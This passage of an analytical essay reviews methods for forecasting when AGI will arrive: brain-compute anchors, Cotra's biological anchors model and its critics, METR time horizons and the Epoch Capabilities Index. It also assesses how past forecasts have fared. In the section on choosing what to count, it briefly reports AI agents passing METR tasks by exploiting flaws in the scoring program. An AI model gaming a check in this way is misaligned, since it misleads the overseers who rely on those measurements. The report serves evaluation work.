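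These figures describe what would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith's shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to building a bridge. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

The Landauer ceiling is about seven million times Carlsmith's best guess. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, it would take 57 years to fall by that factor. So even if someone could tell when computers would be powerful enough for AGI, replacing the ceiling with the best guess would make the date more than half a century earlier.

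The limit is hardly more useful for predicting when computers will stop improving. Carlsmith's example of a good chip, the V100, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second on roughly 300 watts, so each operation uses about a billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. The gap is smaller if each operation erases many bits, but chips will probably run into other obstacles long before this limit. The limit also applies only to erasing information. Michael Frank, whom Carlsmith interviewed for Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, works on reversible computing, which tries to avoid this energy use with algorithms that can run backwards.

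People who have studied the brain's efficiency disagree about how close it comes to the physical limit. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, estimated that the brain's computation takes about half a million times the minimum energy, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out before they can fire again. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* defends a similar view against *Brain Efficiency*, a long post that places the brain much nearer the limit. In the discussion below *Brain Efficiency*, its author wrote that a lack of knowledge about algorithms is holding AGI back, and that 1,000 graphics chips would already be enough to run about 1,000 brain-sized agents. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of what matters, so resolving the disagreement about energy would do little to show when AGI will arrive.

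### From the brain to a date

Long before Carlsmith's report, forecasters used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AGI would arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He extended the trend in computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed in about 2010, and that AGI would arrive then too. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached it in 2008. Moravec's hardware forecast was almost exactly right two decades ahead, but AGI did not follow. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he had moved his AGI date to 2040 by 1999. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

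Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go against itself in training. In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022) explains how Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She used six hypotheses, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

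| Anchor | What it assumes | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
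| Neural network, medium horizon | The tasks last from minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The tasks last from days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

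The anchors depend on judgement as well as biology. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time.

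None of this gives a date, so Cotra extended three trends to get one. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. She also put limits on these trends, such as capping spending at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

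Together, these rates multiply the effective computing power of the largest project by about 2.5 a year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the medium-horizon anchor requires 10¹¹ times as much. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 28 years, which gives 2048. Cotra's model is more complicated, with faster growth in spending before 2025, but its median of 2052 is close.

Cotra therefore still needed extrapolation. Turning facts about brains into a predicted year required a version of Moore's law, one of the things the commenter had told forecasters to ignore. The Wright brothers faced a smaller gap because the engine they needed was almost available.

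When Cotra shared the result in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the figures were still changing and asked readers not to circulate the graphs widely.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky wrote his criticism as a series of imagined conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He accepts that somebody will eventually build AGI, because brains show that the problem can be solved and people keep making progress on it, but he rejects using biology to predict when. He points out that people foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but hardly anyone predicted that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903.

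He argues that the date of AGI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of only the first of these. Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed could not supply the other two, because human engineers might need far more or far less computation than evolution did.

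Yudkowsky points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand less about how they use it.

There is some reason to treat computation differently. Epoch AI points out that many successful AI methods had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation used to train it. These findings support measuring AI progress by computation, but they do not show that the human brain is the right guide to how much computation AGI would require.

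Yudkowsky also argued that estimates like Cotra's would predictably be too high because knowledge accumulates, and by 2040 researchers would have found methods that need less compute than training an enormous model in the style of 2020. Cotra's supporters partly agreed. Epoch AI describes her model as a possible "soft upper bound" because it assumes an unusually inefficient way of building AI, and Karnofsky also sees it as bounding the date rather than pinpointing it.

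Treating the result as an upper bound answers the charge that the report assumed nobody would find a better method. But Karnofsky treated it as both an upper bound and a best guess, which are different things. He suspected that the model was too conservative, yet his own best guesses were similar to its results because he preferred to err on the side of caution with such a large claim.

Cotra's reviewers also questioned how she combined the anchors. The economist David Roodman, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, mainly criticized her for giving weight to all of them. A weighted mixture makes sense if the anchors are rival hypotheses, only one of which is right. If they are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, a forecaster should combine them into one estimate that is more precise than any of them. Anchors of 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ are too far apart to look like measurements of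 the same quantity.

Another complaint was that the model could produce almost any date. One participant in the debate recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the method could give 2030 as easily as 2050, users must start with an intuition about the date and then choose inputs to fit it. The participant said he had started with the inputs, and that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both could be right about different users, which is a good reason to check the inputs separately from the date.

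### Less than 1 per cent by 2043

A brain estimate can also lead to a much more sceptical forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They divided the problem into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

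| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and produce them in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
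| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4 per cent. The first five steps alone bring the chance down to about 1 per cent, so most of the pessimism comes from the steps on technology and manufacturing rather than those on war or regulation.

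The lowest figure, for cost, relies on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. They put an 80 per cent chance on AGI needing between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times that amount. They also estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that their cost-efficiency would improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years.

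That hardware forecast is close to Cotra's. Halving the price every two and a half years makes computation 64 times cheaper after 15 years. The physical limit they considered is also more practical than Landauer's. In an ordinary silicon transistor at room temperature, raising the current tenfold requires increasing the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts. This makes it hard to keep lowering the operating voltage, and therefore the energy each switch uses.

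Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power would make the step about cost and the step about chips and electricity look much easier. If each had a 90 per cent chance, the overall probability would rise to 4.4 per cent, which is eleven times the original result but still below the judges' range.

The rest of the gap comes from the definition of success and the number of steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, and to be widely used. If the definition covered only cognitive tasks, they would not need the step about robots, and their result would be about 0.7 per cent. Cotra forecast only the date when somebody could afford to train a suitable model.

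Multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that they adjusted each probability to assume the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's. But making ten such adjustments fully is difficult. If researchers had already invented AGI that learned faster than people and was cheap to run, it could help design robots and factories, so the estimates of 60 per cent for robots and 46 per cent for factories may be too low. Raising both to 90 per cent would almost triple the overall probability, to 1.2 per cent.

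### How the assumptions have fared

Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the forecast dates, because AGI has not arrived and 2043 is still far off. The inputs are easier to check. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's inputs with later data, drawing on an analysis by John Crox.

Cotra came close on the price of computation and on companies' willingness to spend, which Scott Alexander considers impressive given the size of the data-centre boom. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimates that training became about three times as efficient each year. The computing power of the largest training runs also grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective computing power grew about 10.7-fold a year.

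At that rate, the 10¹¹-fold gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor takes less than 11 years to close, and the date moves from 2048 to about 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the median similarly moved from 2043 to 2030.

Errors in the anchor matter less when growth is faster. If the anchor is a thousand times too low, the forecast date is about eight years too early at 2.5-fold growth a year, but only about three years too early at 10.7-fold. This is why Cotra's strangest assumptions, such as those about nematodes, turned out to matter less than the growth rate, which she had paid little attention to.

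She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the image recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the computation required had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities of a transformative system. This adjustment made her estimate less accurate, since even the original rate, about 1.7-fold a year, was too low. Scott Alexander attributes the low rate to the study's use of an old, easy target, whereas methods at the frontier still had a lot of room to improve.

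The corrected rate is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a 60-fold yearly gain, measured by how much less computing power later models need to match an earlier model's ability. A reader objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could then match them with much less computing power, without any unusual advance in the best algorithms. A forecaster who replaced 3 with 60 would therefore be measuring something different.

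Yudkowsky's criticism has a mixed record. He was right that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was implausible. He pointed out that, at her rate, a program using the techniques of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players a decade later. If algorithms instead improved threefold a year, ten years of progress would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 59,000. His example therefore counts more against her rate than against measuring better algorithms as savings in computation.

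He also expected AGI well before 2050. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Most forecasts have since moved earlier. But Yudkowsky thought researchers would reach AGI by a route outside Cotra's model. Alexander judged that they had not shifted to such a route by February 2026, and that AI had mostly kept improving as the scaling laws implied. The recent success of large models therefore supports Cotra's choice of what to measure, even though it has made her dates look too late.

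Scott Alexander also concludes that the short-horizon anchor was too low, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet they are not AGI. This test is rough because he relies on METR's measurements of how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas Cotra's horizon concerned how much experience a model needs during training. A system might learn from short tasks and still carry out long ones.

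Cotra's model also gave less than a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving by the median date forecast in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated the rates of improvement in prices and algorithms as fixed numbers. If Cotra had given those rates wide ranges too, her median might still have been late, but early dates would have seemed less surprising.

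Cotra has revised her own forecasts several times. By 2022 her median was 2040, according to Epoch AI, partly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She kept underestimating progress, even over much shorter periods. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt much too conservative.

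Most of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps cannot be judged until nearer 2043. Their expectation of modest hardware improvement is consistent with prices so far. But AI has improved rapidly despite slow improvement in chips, because spending and algorithms have also contributed. Whether AGI will be cheap to run is still unknown, since it depends on how much computation a system that does not yet exist will need.

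The AI Futures Project has since replaced the brain as an anchor with METR's measurements of the tasks AI systems can complete. Lifland and colleagues use these measurements to estimate how much effective computing power an automated coder will require.

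## Whether progress in AI itself supplies the missing experience

Davidson thought a forecast based on other technologies stops being useful once people can measure how far AI has come and how fast it is moving. Some forecasters believe they can now measure both. They have no earlier AGI to learn from, but they have several years of test results from AI systems, and they think these results make comparisons with earlier inventions, such as the Wright brothers' airplane, irrelevant.

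*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026 by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sets out the case at length. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. The best models now succeed at three-hour tasks four times out of five. At the same pace, they could complete month-long tasks in 2028 and tasks of several years soon after.

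The charity also extrapolates from revenue. Sales of the most advanced AI come to about $100 billion a year and have more than tripled every year since 2022. Four more years of such growth would bring them to about $10 trillion, just under a tenth of today's world economy, and the charity thinks AI earning that much would be close to doing most remote work. It says that putting the chance of AGI by 2030 below 10 per cent is clearly overconfident, and it puts the chance by 2035 above 50 per cent.

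This argument doesn't rely on an analogy, but it still assumes that the future will resemble the past, so the commenter's complaints about choosing the period and the measure apply to it too.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Ordinary AI tests are poor for tracking progress over time because models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers have to write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put easy and hard tests on one scale by timing how long people take to do the tasks. METR assumes that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute.

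A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out. One can write the curve as

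P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then P is one half.

METR's first results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, show how the curve works. tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's 50 per cent horizon was 137 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes. These two values make b about 0.8 and determine the rest of the curve.

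| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks about half a minute long. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the code would take less time.

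### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a different method to join tests of different difficulty. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Nobody knows C or D in advance, but many models have taken several of the same tests, so a computer can find the values that best fit all the scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

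A rise of 15 points is hard to interpret by itself, so forecasters convert it into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the usual rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is the pace METR measured directly.

The agreement between the two measures suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is weaker evidence about AI in general. Both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark, so a model that had become good only at such tasks would do well on both.

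### Choosing the window

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, even though the models were largely the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend.

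The starting year makes a larger difference. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long it will take for models' horizons to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of work. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The forecaster can get three answers from METR's January figures.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
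| 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 months |

The commenter is therefore right, since a forecaster can more than double the predicted wait by starting the trend earlier. But that choice moves the date by a year, while the choice between electricity and the rarity of radical change as a reference class can move it by many decades. The gap between the fastest and slowest trends widens for more distant targets. A project of five working years takes about 10,000 hours, which the fastest trend reaches in 27 months and the slowest in 60. These figures don't account for forecast errors, which grow with the length of the forecast.

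Later results offer a rough test of the windows. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. METR later put GPT-5 at about three hours. From that starting point, the fastest rate gives 12 hours after nine months and the slowest gives 7. By then METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so even the rate from the most recent window, which came closest, was too slow.

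The shortest window is not always best, because it contains few models and one unusual release can distort the trend line.

### Choosing what to count

METR's figures also depend on how it treats cheating. An agent sometimes passes a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs and has people review them. In June 2026 it estimated a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted these runs. Counting cheating as success rather than failure raises the estimate. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. This range is wider than the one produced by the choice of starting year, and it is for a single model.

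The spread is large partly because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for the models. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

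Data had also been sparse for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

The human times are another weak point. METR (2026) estimated in March that, because of errors in them, the 50 per cent horizons of the best models might need to be cut by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent.

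The second result matters more for forecasting. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, any target would be reached only 1.2 doublings, or about five months, later than forecast. An error that grows with task length would affect forecasts more because it would distort the doubling time itself. Such an error could arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

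METR has since extended its scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer and more open-ended work, and the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand. If they are right, models improving at that rate would reach a horizon of a working month about seven months after Astra, at least at 50 per cent reliability.

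The trend in time horizons at least avoids the commenter's remaining complaint, that a claim of "smooth" progress can never be shown to be false, because METR's line predicts a specific time horizon for each date. The line would have been wrong if the best model of late 2026 had still managed only 16-hour tasks.

### What drives the trend

A trend can hold for years without giving any reason to expect it to continue. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that a forecast which extends a statistical trend without explaining its cause is no better than saying that a wizard did it.

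AI revenue shows the danger of extrapolating from a trend alone. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times world output. Nobody expects this, because people know facts about the economy that the chart doesn't show. Critics conclude that people judge the forecast entirely by this outside knowledge. They also conclude that if only AGI could produce the extrapolated revenue, the extrapolation is not evidence that somebody will build AGI.

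80,000 Hours replies by explaining what has driven progress in AI. It estimates that larger training runs and better algorithms have together raised effective computing power about twelvefold a year. Scaling laws relate computation to performance. When the gains from one use of computation slow, researchers look for another. For example, in 2024, when many people thought progress was stalling, companies began to train models to reason by rewarding them for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions.

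The way errors compound also helps explain why steady improvement might exponentially increase the length of tasks an AI can complete. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it completes them 82 per cent of the time, and the number of steps it can finish half the time rises from about 7 to 69. Each halving of the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon.

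However, this explanation is too simple, because real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and some mistakes can be repaired. It implies that the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 25 minutes.

Knowing the causes also helps a forecaster see when the trend might end, which Popper demanded of people who rely on trends. 80,000 Hours expects computing power to grow more slowly after about 2028. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, so they cannot keep growing by displacing phone chips. New factories need lithography machines made by one Dutch company, ASML. If ASML can support only 20 per cent more chips a year, and chips become 30 per cent more efficient each year, computing power for training will grow by about 50 per cent a year instead of at least tripling.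 The supply of researchers cannot keep doubling every few years either. The charity concludes that AI will either become good enough by about 2030 to sustain its own progress or slow down considerably.

So the reply to Deutsch's objection is a good one for test scores. Forecasters who extrapolate the scores can explain what drives the trend and where that explanation stops applying.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic complicates this account, because it attributes most of the company's faster progress to AI's help with the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR used the company's own version of the Capabilities Index, on which its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation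 was not the reason. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough, and judged that they might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

People did nearly all the research behind the earlier points on the trend line. If METR is right, that condition has changed, so the old slope would be too shallow and the new one might steepen further.

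The data also fit other explanations. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support a single step up at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the points quite well. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Research that speeds itself up would be a far better guide to 2027 than a one-off jump from a larger model, but telling the two apart depends largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

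A separate METR experiment makes AI's contribution look smaller. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real gain. Newer models have since appeared, and such a heavily optimised program is hard to improve. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with reports from Anthropic's staff that the best internal model makes them 12 times as productive, unless most of their work is much easier to speed up.

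### From software tasks to all cognitive work

Computing power and research explain why test scores have risen, but that explanation does not establish that a system with a high enough score would be AGI, which must be able to do virtually any cognitive task.

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. If every field improved at the same pace, these gaps would not matter much. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, visual computer use would trail software by about two years.

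METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which supports this reading. But it could examine only fields that already had suitable tests, and much of what people do at work has no clear right answer.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people who were timed on them so small and biased, that the results are almost no guide to whether AI will replace workers. METR had rated its own tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that tests usually lack, such as limited resources and mistakes with serious consequences. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and he argues that METR should have led with this result. 80,000 Hours answers that models improved on the messier tasks at a similar rate to the others. Both are right about the data, because Witkin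 is describing what AI could do at the time and 80,000 Hours is addressing how soon that would change.

Records from inside the companies are more direct evidence on this, because they cover work that somebody needed done. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026 on the tasks their staff gave to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and broken tools. Converting the Capabilities Index into time horizons gives lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI.

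A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so on its own it would delay a forecast by about 20 months. Differences in human speed explain part of it, because an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon rose far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. But if the gap keeps widening for another year, the time horizon will no longer be a useful guide to the automation of research.

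In its November update, METR found a similar weakness in tasks that require judgement. Its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, as welcoming the more creative tests and being unsurprised by the result.

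80,000 Hours regards this weakness as the strongest argument against its own view. Companies train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction or a business strategy was correct. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time, doing it ten times faster means the same work takes 55 per cent as long, so the engineer's output does not even double. The charity replies that AI can partly grade its own answers, that reasoning skills learned on checkable problems carry over to others, and that performance on messy work is improving from a low base.

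The first people to try flying across the Atlantic knew they had to cover about 1,600 miles without refuelling. Nobody knows the equivalent requirement for AGI. It might be a time horizon of a month on software tasks, or ten years, or no time horizon may be enough if judgement improves separately. 80,000 Hours suggests that a model able to do month-long tasks might be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, which would allow companies to speed up research and reach AGI. This is a reasonable guess about how AI research works, but METR's chart contains no evidence for it.

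### How forecasts of AI have fared

The best-known study of early predictions is the 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the forecast, whatever the decade. They found little difference between experts' predictions and other people's, or between current predictions and those that had already failed.

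This record is less damning than it seems, because as long as AGI does not exist, a forecast of its date can fail only by being too early. A forecast made in 1970 that AGI would arrive in 2200, for example, cannot yet be judged. Sarma and colleagues therefore list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can, however, check their predictions of smaller steps, some of which have been too early and others too late.

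Many forecasts of AI progress were too slow. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

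People who expected rapid progress also underestimated it. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in its hardest tier.

Extending a measured trend did not prevent such errors. One group used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. It expected a horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's probable horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, within months of the last data point. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

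Other forecasts were too fast, especially those for 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that the 50 per cent horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, about four times GPT-5's actual horizon. *AI 2027* projected a score of 85 per cent by the end of that month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. A commenter on tdo's page put the best score at 75 per cent. Another noted that the scenario's steepest curve reached an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026, it found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

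Some forecasters responded by predicting later dates. The Metaculus community's median for general AI moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 in early 2026. Then progress accelerated. By November, thezvi judged the speed-up at Anthropic to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 after all. Within about a year, *AI 2027* had looked too fast and then too slow, though on different measures.

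Since 2022, AI's scores on checkable tests have mostly risen faster than forecasters predicted, with 2025 as a partial exception. But forecasters have tended to expect AI to replace human work too early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected machines to outperform radiologists within five years, and in March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 per cent of code within six months. Neither happened on time. This pattern fits the gap Naam describes, and it gives forecasters some reason to bring forward their dates for test results by more than their dates for AGI.

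### Whether AGI already exists

All this assumes that AGI does not yet exist, which a growing number of people disputed in 2026. In February the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They said generality does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that "We are, like, in the singularity now". About a fifth of the researchers in Cybernews' October survey thought that AGI, loosely defined, already existed.

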